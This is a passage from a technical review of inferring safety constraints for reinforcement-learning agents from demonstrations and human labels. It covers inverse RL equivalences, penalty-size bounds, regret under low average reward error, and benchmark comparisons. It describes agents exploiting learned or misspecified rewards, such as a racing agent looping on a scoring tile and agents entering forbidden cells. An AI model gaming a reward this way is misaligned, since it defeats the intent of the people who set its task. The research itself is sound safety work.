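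$$k \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-\delta/N)} .$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 460 experts for 10 corners and about 92,000 for 1,000 corners. The safety guarantee, by contrast, holds from the first demonstrator onwards, but it assumes exact feature totals. When researchers estimate these totals from a limited number of trajectories, the agent may exceed the budget slightly or, with low probability, by more.

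### Putting the constraint into the reward

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) prove in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for many kinds of constraint, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning solves the same learning problem as learning a separate cost function. The results above therefore may not justify always learning one.

They start from a formulation by Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, which treats constraint inference as a game with three players. Let $r$ be the known task reward, $\pi_E$ the expert's policy and $J(\pi, f)$ the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$. The game is

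$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big[J(\pi_E,\, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c)\Big].$$

One player chooses a policy that beats the expert by as much as possible on the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$. The others choose the cost function $c$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ to make that margin as small as possible. Solving this game requires repeatedly training a constrained agent inside a larger search.

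Hugessen and colleagues observe that the multiplier $\lambda$ is often redundant. If the set of candidate cost functions includes every positive multiple of each of its members, choosing a cost $c$ with $\lambda = 10$ is the same as choosing $10c$ with $\lambda = 1$, so the learner can drop $\lambda$ and search only for a penalty. A neural network with unbounded output roughly meets this condition, but one that outputs a probability doesn't, because ten times 0.5 isn't a probability. Hugessen and colleagues also prove that if rewards and costs are both weighted sums of the same features, any solution of the matching inverse reinforcement learning problem solves the constraint-inference problem.

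This is compatible with the one-decision example, where both versions of the game end with a penalty of 1 on action A, which makes the two actions equally good. The theorem shows that two ways of learning a penalty are equivalent, but not that an agent trained on the penalised reward will keep to a budget.

Yue and colleagues study what happens to the penalty in a new environment. They assume a known task reward and a finite number of states, and compare learning a reward correction from an expert with learning a cost function. The reward correction is a fixed number for each state and action that the agent adds to the task reward, while the cost function is used by the agent as a constraint.

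The correction seems easier to learn than a cost function. The bound on the number of samples needed grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ for a correction and $1/(1-\gamma)^6$ for a cost function, which differ by a factor of 100 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$. These upper bounds don't prove that learning a cost function must take longer, although it did in the grid experiments.

The cost function is safer to transfer. In one of their examples, an agent has to travel up a grid two cells wide to a goal worth 10, with $\gamma = 0.7$. A forbidden cell lies on the direct path, and the expert goes around it. A correction of −3 on the forbidden cell is enough to explain this detour. Just before the cell, going straight on is worth 1.9 and going around is worth 2.4. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and movement on the safe side is less reliable. With the same correction, going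 straight on is now worth 6.8 and going around only 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. Doubling the goal's value alone would have caused this, since going around would then have been worth 4.8.

A hard constraint must hold no matter how much reward breaking it would bring. Yue and colleagues prove that, if estimation errors are small, a cost function learned under a hard constraint blocks every action that would gain more reward than the expert's behaviour in both the old and the new environment. The guarantee doesn't cover forbidden actions that offered no advantage in the old environment, because the expert had no reason to take them anyway. If a new task makes one of them advantageous, the agent may take it. The analysis also assumes that the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state. Such queries would show which of the three cells in the example grid is forbidden,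 but they aren't possible with a fixed set of recordings.

With a soft constraint, even a separate cost function can fail. Suppose entering a cell truly costs 1 and the budget is 0.8, ignoring discounting. A learned cost of 0.85 also exceeds the budget, so it is enough to explain why the expert stays away. In a new environment, an agent that heads for the cell gets there only 90% of the time. The true expected cost is 0.9, which is over budget, but the learned cost is $0.85 \times 0.9 = 0.765$, so the agent heads for the cell. This failure came from a change in the environment's dynamics. A change in reward alone did less damage in one grid with a soft constraint, where the learned cost function remained safe as the goal's value rose from 1 to 2, the highest value tested. The learned correction was unsafe at 1.6.

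### Whether the results conflict

Hugessen and colleagues write that nothing is lost in transfer when ordinary inverse reinforcement learning replaces constraint inference. They have a different use in mind from Yue and colleagues, which is why the two findings seem to conflict. Yue and colleagues add the learned correction to the new task's reward without rescaling it, whereas Hugessen and colleagues propose using the learned penalty as a cost function in a new constrained problem, where the algorithm finds a new multiplier. On the example grid, a small learned penalty of fixed size may no longer deter the agent when the detour gets longer, but the detour's length doesn't matter if the agent treats any cell with a penalty as forbidden.

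This conversion works only if the learned penalty is zero wherever the agent is allowed to go. A bonus of 4.5 points for a cell on the long route would explain the same demonstration without identifying a forbidden cell. Hugessen and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the learned cost positive, and one version of their method also pushes it towards zero in states the expert visited.

The budget for a soft constraint must also be on the same scale as the learned cost. In the one-decision task where A is worth 3, the learned penalty on A is 3 but its true cost is 1, so a budget of 0.5 would be far too strict. Kim and colleagues set the limit to the expert's total under the learned cost, which here gives $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ and restores the right policy. This limit would also be too strict if the expert stayed well below the true budget.

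| Result | Task reward | Constraints covered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues, learned reward | unknown | soft, where the best safe policy must mix actions | some optimal policies are unsafe |
| Lindner and colleagues, shared penalty | known | soft, as above | one penalty may not fit two tasks |
| Hugessen and colleagues | known | any set of costs that includes all positive multiples | learning a penalty is equivalent to learning a cost and a multiplier |
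| Yue and colleagues | known | hard, or soft with an expert that never randomises | a separate cost transfers more safely than a fixed correction |

The condition in the last row excludes the mixed policies that both of Lindner and colleagues' propositions rely on, so the results don't contradict each other. The practical difference between them depends mostly on whether the safety rule is a budget or a prohibition.

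### How large a penalty has to be

When a constraint is a prohibition, a large enough penalty can replace it. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for how large the penalty must be. The task reward is hand-written rather than learned from preferences or demonstrations, and the agent is told which states are unsafe. The paper also assumes no discounting and that an episode ends as soon as the agent enters an unsafe state. The aim is to make the probability of entering an unsafe state as low as the environment allows, which may be above zero if movement is partly random.

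Let $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest rewards for a single step. The reward for entering an unsafe state should be below

$$\bar R = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}.$$

The diameter $D$ is the longest average time any policy takes to finish an episode. The controllability $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of finishing safely. It is 1 if the agent fully determines the outcome and close to 0 if the outcome is mostly luck. The numerator reflects how much task reward an agent could gain by taking a risk. Dividing by $C$ makes the penalty larger when a riskier policy raises the chance of an accident only slightly, because the agent then incurs the penalty only slightly more often.

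In the paper's simplest example, every step has a reward of −1, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. If entering the unsafe state also has a reward of −1, the agent goes straight there to end the episode early. The formula gives a threshold of $-1 \times 2/1 = -2$, so a penalty of more than 2 points makes the agent go to the goal instead.

The formula gives a penalty that is always sufficient, but smaller ones sometimes work. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' claim that every smaller penalty leads to unsafe behaviour is therefore too strong. If entering the forbidden cell on the example grid ended the episode, the short route would never reach the goal, and the agent would take the long route without any extra penalty. The formula would still give −80, because single-step rewards on that grid range from −1 to 9 and the long route takes 8 steps.

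Even so, the result helps explain why learned penalties are fragile. The formula depends on the range of rewards and not on the particular task, so a penalty of this size remains sufficient when the task reward changes within that range. Demonstrations provide little information about a penalty's size once it is big enough to explain them, so there is no reason to expect a learned penalty to be this large. Simply choosing an enormous penalty has a drawback too, because agents in the experiments took longer to learn when the penalty was large.

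### Low average error and high regret

Developers often check a learned reward by measuring its error on data they held back from training. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret for the agent trained on that reward. They also prove that for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward function with that error can still lead to high regret.

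The two statements are consistent because what counts as low enough depends on the data. Suppose each combination of state and action makes up at least a share $d$ of the data, and the learned reward is wrong by $\varepsilon$ on average. The error on any single combination is then at most $\varepsilon/d$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the learned return of any policy is off by at most $T\varepsilon/d$, so the regret of the policy that looks best is at most

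$$\frac{2T\varepsilon}{d} .$$

For given data, a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes this bound as low as we like. But if some state is very rare in the data, $d$ is tiny and the bound is useless unless $\varepsilon$ is even smaller.

In the example grid, let $q$ be the share of the data that comes from the forbidden cell, and suppose that this cell is the rarest on either route. A learned reward that is correct everywhere else but has no penalty on this cell is wrong by 20 points there, so its average error is $20q$. It sends the agent down the short route, with a regret of 16. The average error alone can rule this out only if it is below $16q$, because the learned reward must misjudge the difference between the routes by at least 16 points before the agent prefers the short one.

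| Share of data from the forbidden cell | Average error with the penalty missing | Average error that guarantees the safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | below 0.16 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 | below 0.0016 |
| 0.0001% | 0.00002 | below 0.000016 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

In the second row, a developer would see an average error of 0.002 on a scale where the goal is worth 10, and would probably be satisfied. The regret is the same in every row. In the last row, all the demonstrations are safe, and a reward function with no penalty makes no errors on the data.

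The error is also hard to measure. If 0.01% of the data comes from the forbidden cell, a test set of 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no steps from that cell. The reward with the missing penalty would then have a measured error of exactly zero. Gleave and colleagues prove a regret bound for their own measure of the distance between reward functions, but that bound also depends on how well the data cover the states that trained agents visit.

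A common precaution, especially with language models, is to penalise the agent for moving too far from a reference policy whose behaviour is already acceptable. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems remain. With the usual form of this penalty, the trained agent's probability of taking a route is proportional to the reference policy's probability times $e^{\hat G/\beta}$, where $\hat G$ is the route's learned return and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy takes the short route once in 1,000 episodes, and the learned reward again lacks the penalty on the forbidden cell. The trained agent then takes the short route in 0.7% of episodes with $\beta = 2$, 5% with $\beta = 1$, and 75% with $\beta = 0.5$.

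## Simulated tests of constraints learned from demonstrations

Many proofs about constraint inference assume a perfect optimiser or unlimited data. Experimenters have neither, so their tests give a better idea of how the methods work in practice. In nearly all the experiments below, the researchers write both the task reward and the true constraint by hand, and give the learner the reward but not the constraint.

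### Searching for the most likely constraint

Several methods start from the same formula, which adds a set of prohibitions $C$ to the maximum-entropy model. A demonstrator who obeys $C$ never takes a trajectory $\tau$ that breaks it, so the likelihood of $N$ independent demonstrations $\mathcal D$ is

$$P(\mathcal D \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{G(\tau_i)}\,\mathbf 1_C(\tau_i)}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau} e^{G(\tau)}\,\mathbf 1_C(\tau),$$

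where $\mathbf 1_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory obeys $C$ and 0 otherwise. Since the reward is fixed, the only way to raise the likelihood is to make $Z(C)$ smaller, which means forbidding trajectories that the demonstrator would probably have taken without the rule. On the example grid, a demonstrator with no safety rule takes the long route 1.8% of the time. Forbidding any cell on the short route raises that to 100%.

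Taken literally, the formula favours forbidding everything that no demonstration contains. Scobee and Sastry avoid this with a greedy search that adds one prohibition at a time, always choosing the one that excludes the most remaining probability. A prohibition can cover a single state, a single action or a feature such as a tile's colour. After any number of rounds, the chosen prohibitions exclude at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size would. The search stops when the next prohibition would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated behaviour. They measure this match with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ.

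A prohibition that excludes a share $p$ of the trajectories the model currently predicts lowers the divergence by $-\ln(1-p)$. With their stopping threshold of 0.1, the search leaves out any prohibition that would exclude less than about 9.5% of those trajectories. It therefore won't find a rule that people would rarely break even without knowing about it.

In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the true constraints included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right of the start, so agents had almost no reason to make that move, and the search left the ban out. A lower threshold lets the search add weaker prohibitions, but in the same experiment it also led to more false ones, especially with few demonstrations.

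### A neural network in place of the search

A search over individual cells isn't practical for a robot whose state consists of a hundred continuous measurements. Anwar and colleagues therefore train a neural network $\zeta_\theta$ that assigns each state and action a permission value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The permission value of a whole trajectory, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, is the product of the values along it, and it replaces $\mathbf 1_C(\tau)$ in the formula. Training changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average log-likelihood fastest, which is the gradient

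$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \ln \zeta_\theta(\tau_i) \;-\; \mathbb E_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The first term raises permission values along the expert's trajectories, and the second lowers them along the trajectories of $\pi_\theta$, an agent trained under the current permission values. The two terms cancel in places that the expert and the agent visit equally often. Over time, the network learns to forbid the places that the agent visits and the expert doesn't.

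Training alternates between the agent and the network. The agent learns to maximise the task reward while keeping the average of $1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ below a small budget, and the network then learns from the new agent's trajectories. Because retraining the agent after every small change to the network would be slow, Anwar and colleagues reuse an earlier agent's trajectories, weighting each step by the ratio of its new permission value to its old one, and train a new agent once the permission values have changed too much. They also add a term that pushes all permission values towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

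Even so, the network may forbid more than the greedy search would. Suppose each cell on the example grid has its own permission value. The agent crosses all three cells of the short route and the expert crosses none, so the gradient lowers all three values equally. The greedy search would forbid one cell and then stop, because forbidding a second would exclude nothing more.

One of Anwar and colleagues' tests is a small racing game in which the agent is supposed to drive clockwise around a track and gets 3 points each time it enters a golden tile. An unconstrained agent steps back and forth on one tile and scores more than an expert who drives laps. In the other tests, two simulated robots, the two-legged half-cheetah and the four-legged ant, must not go more than 3 units backwards, although walking backwards is easier for them than forwards. Agents trained with the learned constraints performed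 about as well as the experts.

### Classifiers and distributions

Liu and colleagues compared four neural methods in their benchmark. One was Anwar and colleagues' method, which the benchmark calls maximum entropy constraint learning (MECL). Two others, which Anwar and colleagues had introduced as baselines, train a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's.

In binary classifier constraint learning (BC2L), the classifier's output serves as the permission value, and the agent again has a cost and a budget. If the agent has learned to behave exactly like the expert, the best possible classifier could no longer tell them apart and would output 0.5 for every step they take. BC2L would then assign a cost of one half to safe steps. MECL avoids this weakness because the maximum-entropy gradient is zero when the agent matches the expert, which leaves the permission values unchanged.

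Generative adversarial constraint learning (GACL) has no budget. It adds the logarithm of the classifier's output to the task reward:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \ln \zeta(s,a).$$

The agent loses 0.1 points for a step with an output of 0.9 and 4.6 points for a step with an output of 0.01. The penalty grows without limit as the output approaches zero. Of the four methods, GACL comes closest to learning a single reward function that contains the safety rule.

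Variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL), Liu and colleagues' own method, learns a distribution over permission values. For each state and action, a network outputs the two parameters of a beta distribution, which describes an uncertain number between 0 and 1. With both parameters equal to 2, for example, the permission value is 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.22. With both equal to 50, the average is the same, but the standard deviation is only 0.05. Training maximises

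$$\mathbb E_{q}\big[\ln P(\mathcal D \mid \zeta)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\zeta)\,\|\,p(\zeta)\big),$$

where $q$ is the learned distribution and $p$ is a distribution chosen beforehand. The first term rewards a good fit to the demonstrations, and the second discourages the network from moving away from $p$ without enough evidence. During training, the agent has to satisfy constraints sampled from the distribution. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes it more cautious where the evidence is weak.

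### Results on five robots and a motorway

The benchmark uses five simulated robots. The half-cheetah, the ant and a two-legged walker must not go more than 3 units backwards, and a swimmer must not go more than 0.5 units forwards. All four are rewarded for the distance they cover, and the forbidden direction is the easier one to move in. The fifth task is to balance a pole on a cart. The agent earns 0.1 points per step on the right and 1 point per step once it is at least 0.01 units to the left of the centre, but it must not go more than 0.015 units to the left.

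For the driving tasks, Liu and colleagues cut the motorway recordings into 3,041 scenarios. The agent controls one car while the others follow their recorded paths. The agent has to reach its destination in time without leaving the road or hitting another car. One version of the task has only the planted speed limit, and the other only the minimum gap.

The table gives the share of 100 test runs that had a violation, and then the average feasible reward. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

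| Environment | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% / 3,480 | 47% / 870 | 40% / 3,020 | 0% / 3,810 |
| Ant | 0% / 7,210 | 0% / 12,000 | 0% / 8,550 | 2% / 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 100% / 0.85 | 58% / 5.7 | 73% / 1.0 | 39% / 6.6 |
| Walker | 0% / 28 | 0% / 49 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
| Swimmer | 42% / 578 | 84% / 141 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |
| Driving, speed limit | 14% / −19 | 33% / −0.3 | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 |
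| Driving, minimum gap | 19% / −17 | 33% / 3.8 | 41% / 2.2 | 31% / 4.6 |

No method is best everywhere. GACL has the lowest violation rate, sometimes tied, in six of the seven environments, but also the lowest feasible reward in five. VICRL has the highest feasible reward in four environments and fairly low violation rates in most, but it breaks the rule in 59% of the swimmer's runs and about a quarter to a third of the driving runs.

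GACL's driving results illustrate why a low violation rate is not enough. Its agents left the road far more often than the other methods' agents, and Liu and colleagues conclude that adding penalties directly to the reward can produce much worse control. The other methods' agents, however, often collided, especially in the task with a minimum gap.

All the methods did badly on the pendulum. An agent that kept the cart in the narrow strip between the edge of the high-reward region and the forbidden region could earn almost 100 points in an episode, but the best average was 6.6. GACL's agents entered the forbidden region in every run. They earned only 0.85 points before doing so, and each step is worth at least 0.1, so they must have entered it within about eight steps on average.

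Some differences in the table are too small to matter. In the speed-limit task, the rewards of BC2L, MECL and VICRL have standard deviations of more than 11 points, so we can't rank them by reward. Even large differences in violation rate can be uncertain. Liu and colleagues trained each method five times on the robots and tested for differences from VICRL in each run. For BC2L's 47% on the half-cheetah against VICRL's 0%, the average p-value was 0.08, although they mark the difference as significant in their main table. The ± values they report with the robots' violation rates add little information beyond the rates themselves, because they are close to $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$.

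In a further test, the driving agent had to learn both rules at once. Violation rates stayed about the same, but rewards fell considerably.

Liu and colleagues used four 7-by-7 grids, where they could compare the learned constraints directly with the planted ones. Most of the methods produced agents that behaved much like the expert, yet the learned constraints were very different from the planted ones and usually forbade more cells. MECL and VICRL both include a term to keep the constraint small, but it had little effect.

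### Flawed demonstrations and noisy movement

The main results come from demonstrations without violations. To test less reliable experts, Liu and colleagues inserted random actions while generating the data, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the rule. On the half-cheetah, violation rates rose and feasible rewards fell as that share increased. Performance fell most for GACL and BC2L. MECL was the most robust, although its performance also dropped sharply at 80%.

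MECL's gradient explains its robustness. If the expert occasionally enters a forbidden area but the agent goes there much more often, the gradient's second term is larger than its first, so the permission value still falls. The original greedy search does not tolerate occasional violations by the expert.

Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the robots' movements at every step. The methods performed well until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.1. Moderate noise even lowered the violation rates of MECL and BC2L, because the learned constraints became stricter. A lower violation rate in a noisy environment therefore doesn't mean that the method has learned the rule more accurately.

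### Later results on the same robots

Hugessen and colleagues tested their proposal to use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to learn the constraint as a penalty. Their basic version keeps the learned penalty between 0 and 20. The extended version removes the upper limit and instead discourages penalties in states the expert visited. It also uses separate networks to estimate future reward and future penalty, and periodically resets the last layer of the second network so that it can adapt as the learned constraint changes.

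They ran both versions on the five robots, with five training runs each, and compared them with MECL and GACL. They scored the last 50 test episodes and summarised the results with four statistics, including the mean and the median across all robots. The basic version had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL on three of the four statistics. The extended version did as well on violations and also earned significantly more feasible reward on all four statistics. Most of the improvement in reward came from replacing the fixed limit with the term for expert states.

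The results behind this average varied widely between robots. On three of them, at least one version of the new method earned clearly more feasible reward than MECL with a similar violation rate, but on the other two the confidence intervals overlapped for both measures. The comparison also changes both the method and the reinforcement learning algorithm, because Hugessen and colleagues trained their agents with SAC, while MECL and GACL used PPO. They tried to separate the effects by running MECL with SAC, but none of six combinations of learning rates worked consistently. They therefore conclude that the simpler approach can compete with constraint inference, not that it is always better. They left out BC2L and VICRL, so it is unclear whether their method would beat the strongest one in the benchmark.

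When some of the half-cheetah demonstrations broke the rule, the extended version and MECL both had violation rates near zero, even with 80% of the demonstrations flawed. GACL earned no feasible reward. The extended version earned more than MECL, but the difference was significant only when 20% of the demonstrations were flawed. MECL's low violation rate is surprising, because Liu and colleagues had measured a rate of 40% for it on the same robot with flawless demonstrations. Hugessen and colleagues used the benchmark's code and settings, so a single published score for one of these methods is probably not very reliable.

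Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues let the user choose how cautious the learned constraint should be. Like VICRL, their method describes permission values with a beta distribution, but it applies the distribution to whole trajectories and uses a low percentile instead of samples. At a confidence level of 90%, it uses the 10th percentile, and the true value has a 90% probability of being higher, according to the model. For example, a distribution with parameters 2 and 1 has an average of 0.67 and a 10th percentile of 0.32. With ten times as much evidence, the parameters are 20 and 10, and the 10th percentile rises to 0.56 while the average stays the same. More demonstrations therefore allow a less restrictive constraint at the same confidence level.

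At a confidence level of 70%, the violation rate fell below 30% on every robot except the pendulum. On the walker, at a confidence level of 80%, it fell below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and the reward increased with the number of demonstrations. Raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

These results match the chosen levels, but the confidence level concerns the probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. It does not limit the violation rate. If a learned constraint is too weak, the agent may break the true one in every episode. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee an agent without violations. The method is also slow with large data sets, because it compares each of the agent's trajectories with every demonstration.

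The robot scores from these studies shouldn't be ranked together. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every movement, twice the level at which Liu and colleagues saw performance suffer. Their episodes for the ant, the walker and the swimmer last up to 1,000 steps instead of 500, which gives an agent more time to earn reward and to break the rule. Anwar and colleagues report violation rates per step, not per episode.

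### Human demonstrators in harder tasks

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* tests a method called SafeQIL on four tasks that are more varied than the robot benchmark. An agent has to reach a goal among several hazards, move in a circle between boundaries, press buttons or push an object. People controlling the simulated robots with a keyboard provided 40 demonstrations per task and incurred no safety costs. The learner knows the hand-written task reward but never observes the simulator's hand-written costs.

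SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate whether a state resembles the demonstrated ones, instead of trying to recover the rule. The agent receives the task reward in familiar states and, in unfamiliar ones, a penalty that grows as the state looks less familiar. SafeQIL also limits the estimated future reward in an unfamiliar state to that of a matched state from the demonstrations. This is meant to stop the agent from entering unfamiliar states because of an overestimated reward, while still letting it learn how to return to safety.

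The table gives the average cost per episode followed by the task reward, from 40 test episodes for each of three training runs. The imitation method trains an agent only to resemble the demonstrators.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation | Unconstrained agent (SAC) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 34 / 5.3 | 63 / 21.9 | 45 / 7.2 | 49 / 27.5 | 0 / 11.4 |
| Move in a circle | 29 / 27.1 | 5 / 26.3 | 34 / 11.9 | 392 / 58.8 | 0 / 24.3 |
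| Press buttons | 70 / −3.8 | 35 / −14.1 | 98 / 0.1 | 299 / 19.5 | 0 / 14.1 |
| Push an object | 57 / −0.6 | 56 / −9.1 | 88 / 0.8 | 245 / 1.5 | 0 / 7.5 |

VICRL did best in the circle task, where the constraint is a simple boundary much like those in the robot benchmark. In the last two tasks, it reduced the cost but failed at the tasks. SafeQIL reduced the cost in all four tasks but also accomplished little in the last two. None of the methods came close to matching the human demonstrators, who incurred zero cost and earned more reward than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks.

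In the first task, the constraint VICRL learned probably made little difference to safety. VICRL's agent had a cost of 63, against 57 for an unconstrained agent with the same settings, both trained with PPO. VICRL's result also varied by about 11 between training runs. An unconstrained agent trained with SAC had a lower cost, 49, but that difference may come partly from the training algorithm. MECL's results were similar, with a cost of 63 against 61 for PPO alone.

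MECL was also very sensitive to its settings. In the circle task, one set gave a cost of 178 and a reward of 28.4, while another gave a cost of 34 and a reward of 8.2. SafeQIL's average in the button task is also uncertain, because its standard deviation of 73 is larger than the average.

The comparison doesn't include an informed agent, so some of the remaining cost may come from the training algorithm rather than a failure to learn the rule. The human results show only that the tasks can be done safely. Because these scores are costs, they can't be compared with the percentages in the robot benchmark.

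### Learning without unsafe behaviour

All the neural methods described so far train an agent that may repeatedly break the rule before the method has learned it. Offline methods avoid this by learning from a fixed data set, but the main existing one also needs a second data set from policies that may have broken the rule. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. It assumes the reward is known and learns everything else, including a model of how actions change the state.

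Their method uses two sources of evidence. The first is a set of mathematical conditions, known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, that hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. Roughly, if an expert could get more reward by changing an action slightly and doesn't, some constraint must be in the way. Suppose a driver earns reward equal to the speed $v$ and stays at exactly 30 metres per second, and let $c(v) \le 0$ represent the unknown limit. Ignoring the car's dynamics, the conditions require

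$$1 = \lambda\, c'(30), \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, c(30) = 0.$$

The first equation rules out $\lambda = 0$, so the last one requires $c(30) = 0$, meaning the driver is exactly at the limit. The method trains a neural network for $c$ so that the demonstrations satisfy such conditions as closely as possible.

The second source is a set of trajectories that the method generates with the learned model. These are close to the demonstrated ones but would have earned more reward. Because the expert didn't choose them, the method treats them as examples of violations, and nobody has to carry them out. In simulated robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that the method learns more accurate constraints and produces safer agents than existing offline methods.

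Both kinds of evidence depend on near-optimal demonstrations. If the true limit is 40 and a cautious driver stays at 30, the method will learn a limit of 30, and the agent will be safe but slow. If a careless driver goes 45, the demonstration would count as evidence that 45 is allowed. The learned model must also be accurate near the demonstrations, or the alternatives may be impossible to carry out or less rewarding than they appear.

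### What planted constraints leave out

Most of the planted rules set a single limit on position, speed or distance. Liu and colleagues describe their robot tasks as a stepping stone to more complicated constraints. They note that people keep a larger distance from trucks and drive more slowly on crowded roads, but the planted gap is 20 metres regardless of vehicle type or traffic. The methods also usually assume that the current state and action alone determine whether a step is allowed. A rule such as "stop before you enter the junction" depends on what the car did a moment ago, so the learner can represent it only if the state includes that information.

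The benchmark omits rules that matter only rarely, because the test needs a rule that an unconstrained agent often breaks. Such rules are harder to learn. Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold excludes them, and in MECL, the term that lowers a state's permission value is proportional to how often the agent visits that state, so a rarely visited hazard has little influence on training. Learning to avoid a wall that the agent would otherwise cross in almost every episode is therefore weak evidence that the same method would learn to avoid a rare hazard.

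The driving benchmark uses demonstrations from agents trained to follow the planted rule, because the recorded drivers' own rules are unknown. These agents optimise the same reward function that the learner is given, and they are trained with the same Lagrangian algorithm that three of the four methods use to train their own agents. Real drivers also care about comfort, fuel and many other things. If the learner's reward function leaves out some of these preferences, it may infer a prohibition on rapid acceleration from drivers who only prefer to drive smoothly.

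Human violations are also likely to differ from those in the benchmark, which are caused by random actions. If most drivers speed on the same empty stretch of road, speeding will consistently appear to be allowed there. A method that tolerates scattered mistakes may still fail when violations are this consistent.

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot wide. They learned the task reward from walks across the same floor without the obstacle, then searched for prohibitions that would explain how the walks changed when the obstacle was present. The search correctly found an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the cells the obstacle covered as forbidden, but this was enough to make the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three free cells as forbidden.

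The experimenters had placed the obstacle themselves, so they knew the true constraint and could check the result without relying on simulated experts. However, this design requires people to do the same task with and without the hazard, which is easy with an obstacle on the floor but would be hard to arrange for the rules that drivers follow on a motorway.

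## Tests of rewards and costs learned from human feedback

People who label or compare behaviour can point to a violation directly, unlike an expert who only demonstrates safe behaviour, but they have to see the violation first. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) explains that with earlier feedback methods, people judge what the agent has already done. A robot therefore has to drive into a ditch before anyone can label the ditch as unsafe.

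### Labelling imagined behaviour

Reddy and colleagues avoid this with imagined trajectories. Their method, ReQueST, learns a reward function in five steps:

1. Record an agent moving around the training environment, and train a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Use this model to generate trajectories that would be informative to label.
3. Ask the user to label every step as good, neutral or unsafe.
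4. Train several neural networks, called an ensemble, on all the labels so far. Go back to step 2 until the user is satisfied with the result.
5. Deploy an agent that plans its actions with the environment model and the learned reward.

In step 2, the method searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful a label would be, $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the environment model, and $\lambda$ controls how realistic the trajectory has to be. There are four versions of $J$, and each produces its own trajectory. The first looks for states on which the ensemble disagrees. The second looks for the highest predicted reward, which can expose behaviour that the networks wrongly rate as good. The third looks for the lowest predicted reward, to collect more examples of danger, and the fourth for trajectories unlike those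 already labelled.

Searching only for disagreement would miss some mistakes. If two networks give a state a 90% probability of being unsafe and two give it 10%, the search will favour that state. But if all four wrongly give it 1%, only the other searches could show it to the user.

The labels determine where a penalty applies, but the researchers set its size by hand. In a navigation task, a good step earns 1 point and an unsafe step loses 10. In a car-racing game, a new patch of road earns 10 points and each step on the grass loses 1, so the agent gains points overall by driving over the grass for up to nine steps to reach one new patch.

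The navigation task has a goal near the lower left corner of a square and a trap near the upper right. The agent starts at the lower left in training and at the upper right in the test, so in the test it has to get around the trap. Two comparison methods collected labels only on trajectories an agent had carried out in training. Those agents rarely went near the trap, so their reward models detected none of the unsafe states, and the final agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one.

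However, the users in these experiments were programs that applied the true labels without error. The navigation task also skipped the first step, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the environment model by hand. Each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map. They describe the set-up as a sanity check in which unrestricted queries should succeed and realistic ones should fail. When the test began in the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods. Avoiding the trap also didn't guarantee success. The charts that Leike and Reddy published show the agent reaching the goal in only about 60% to 80% of test runs.

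Most of the benefit in this task probably came from being able to ask about any state. Asking about random points on the map also worked, but it took more labels. The targeted search mattered more in the racing game, where the environment model was learned from images. There, leaving out the search for low predicted reward hurt performance most, because the car rarely drives onto the grass without it.

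### Human labellers in a 3D world

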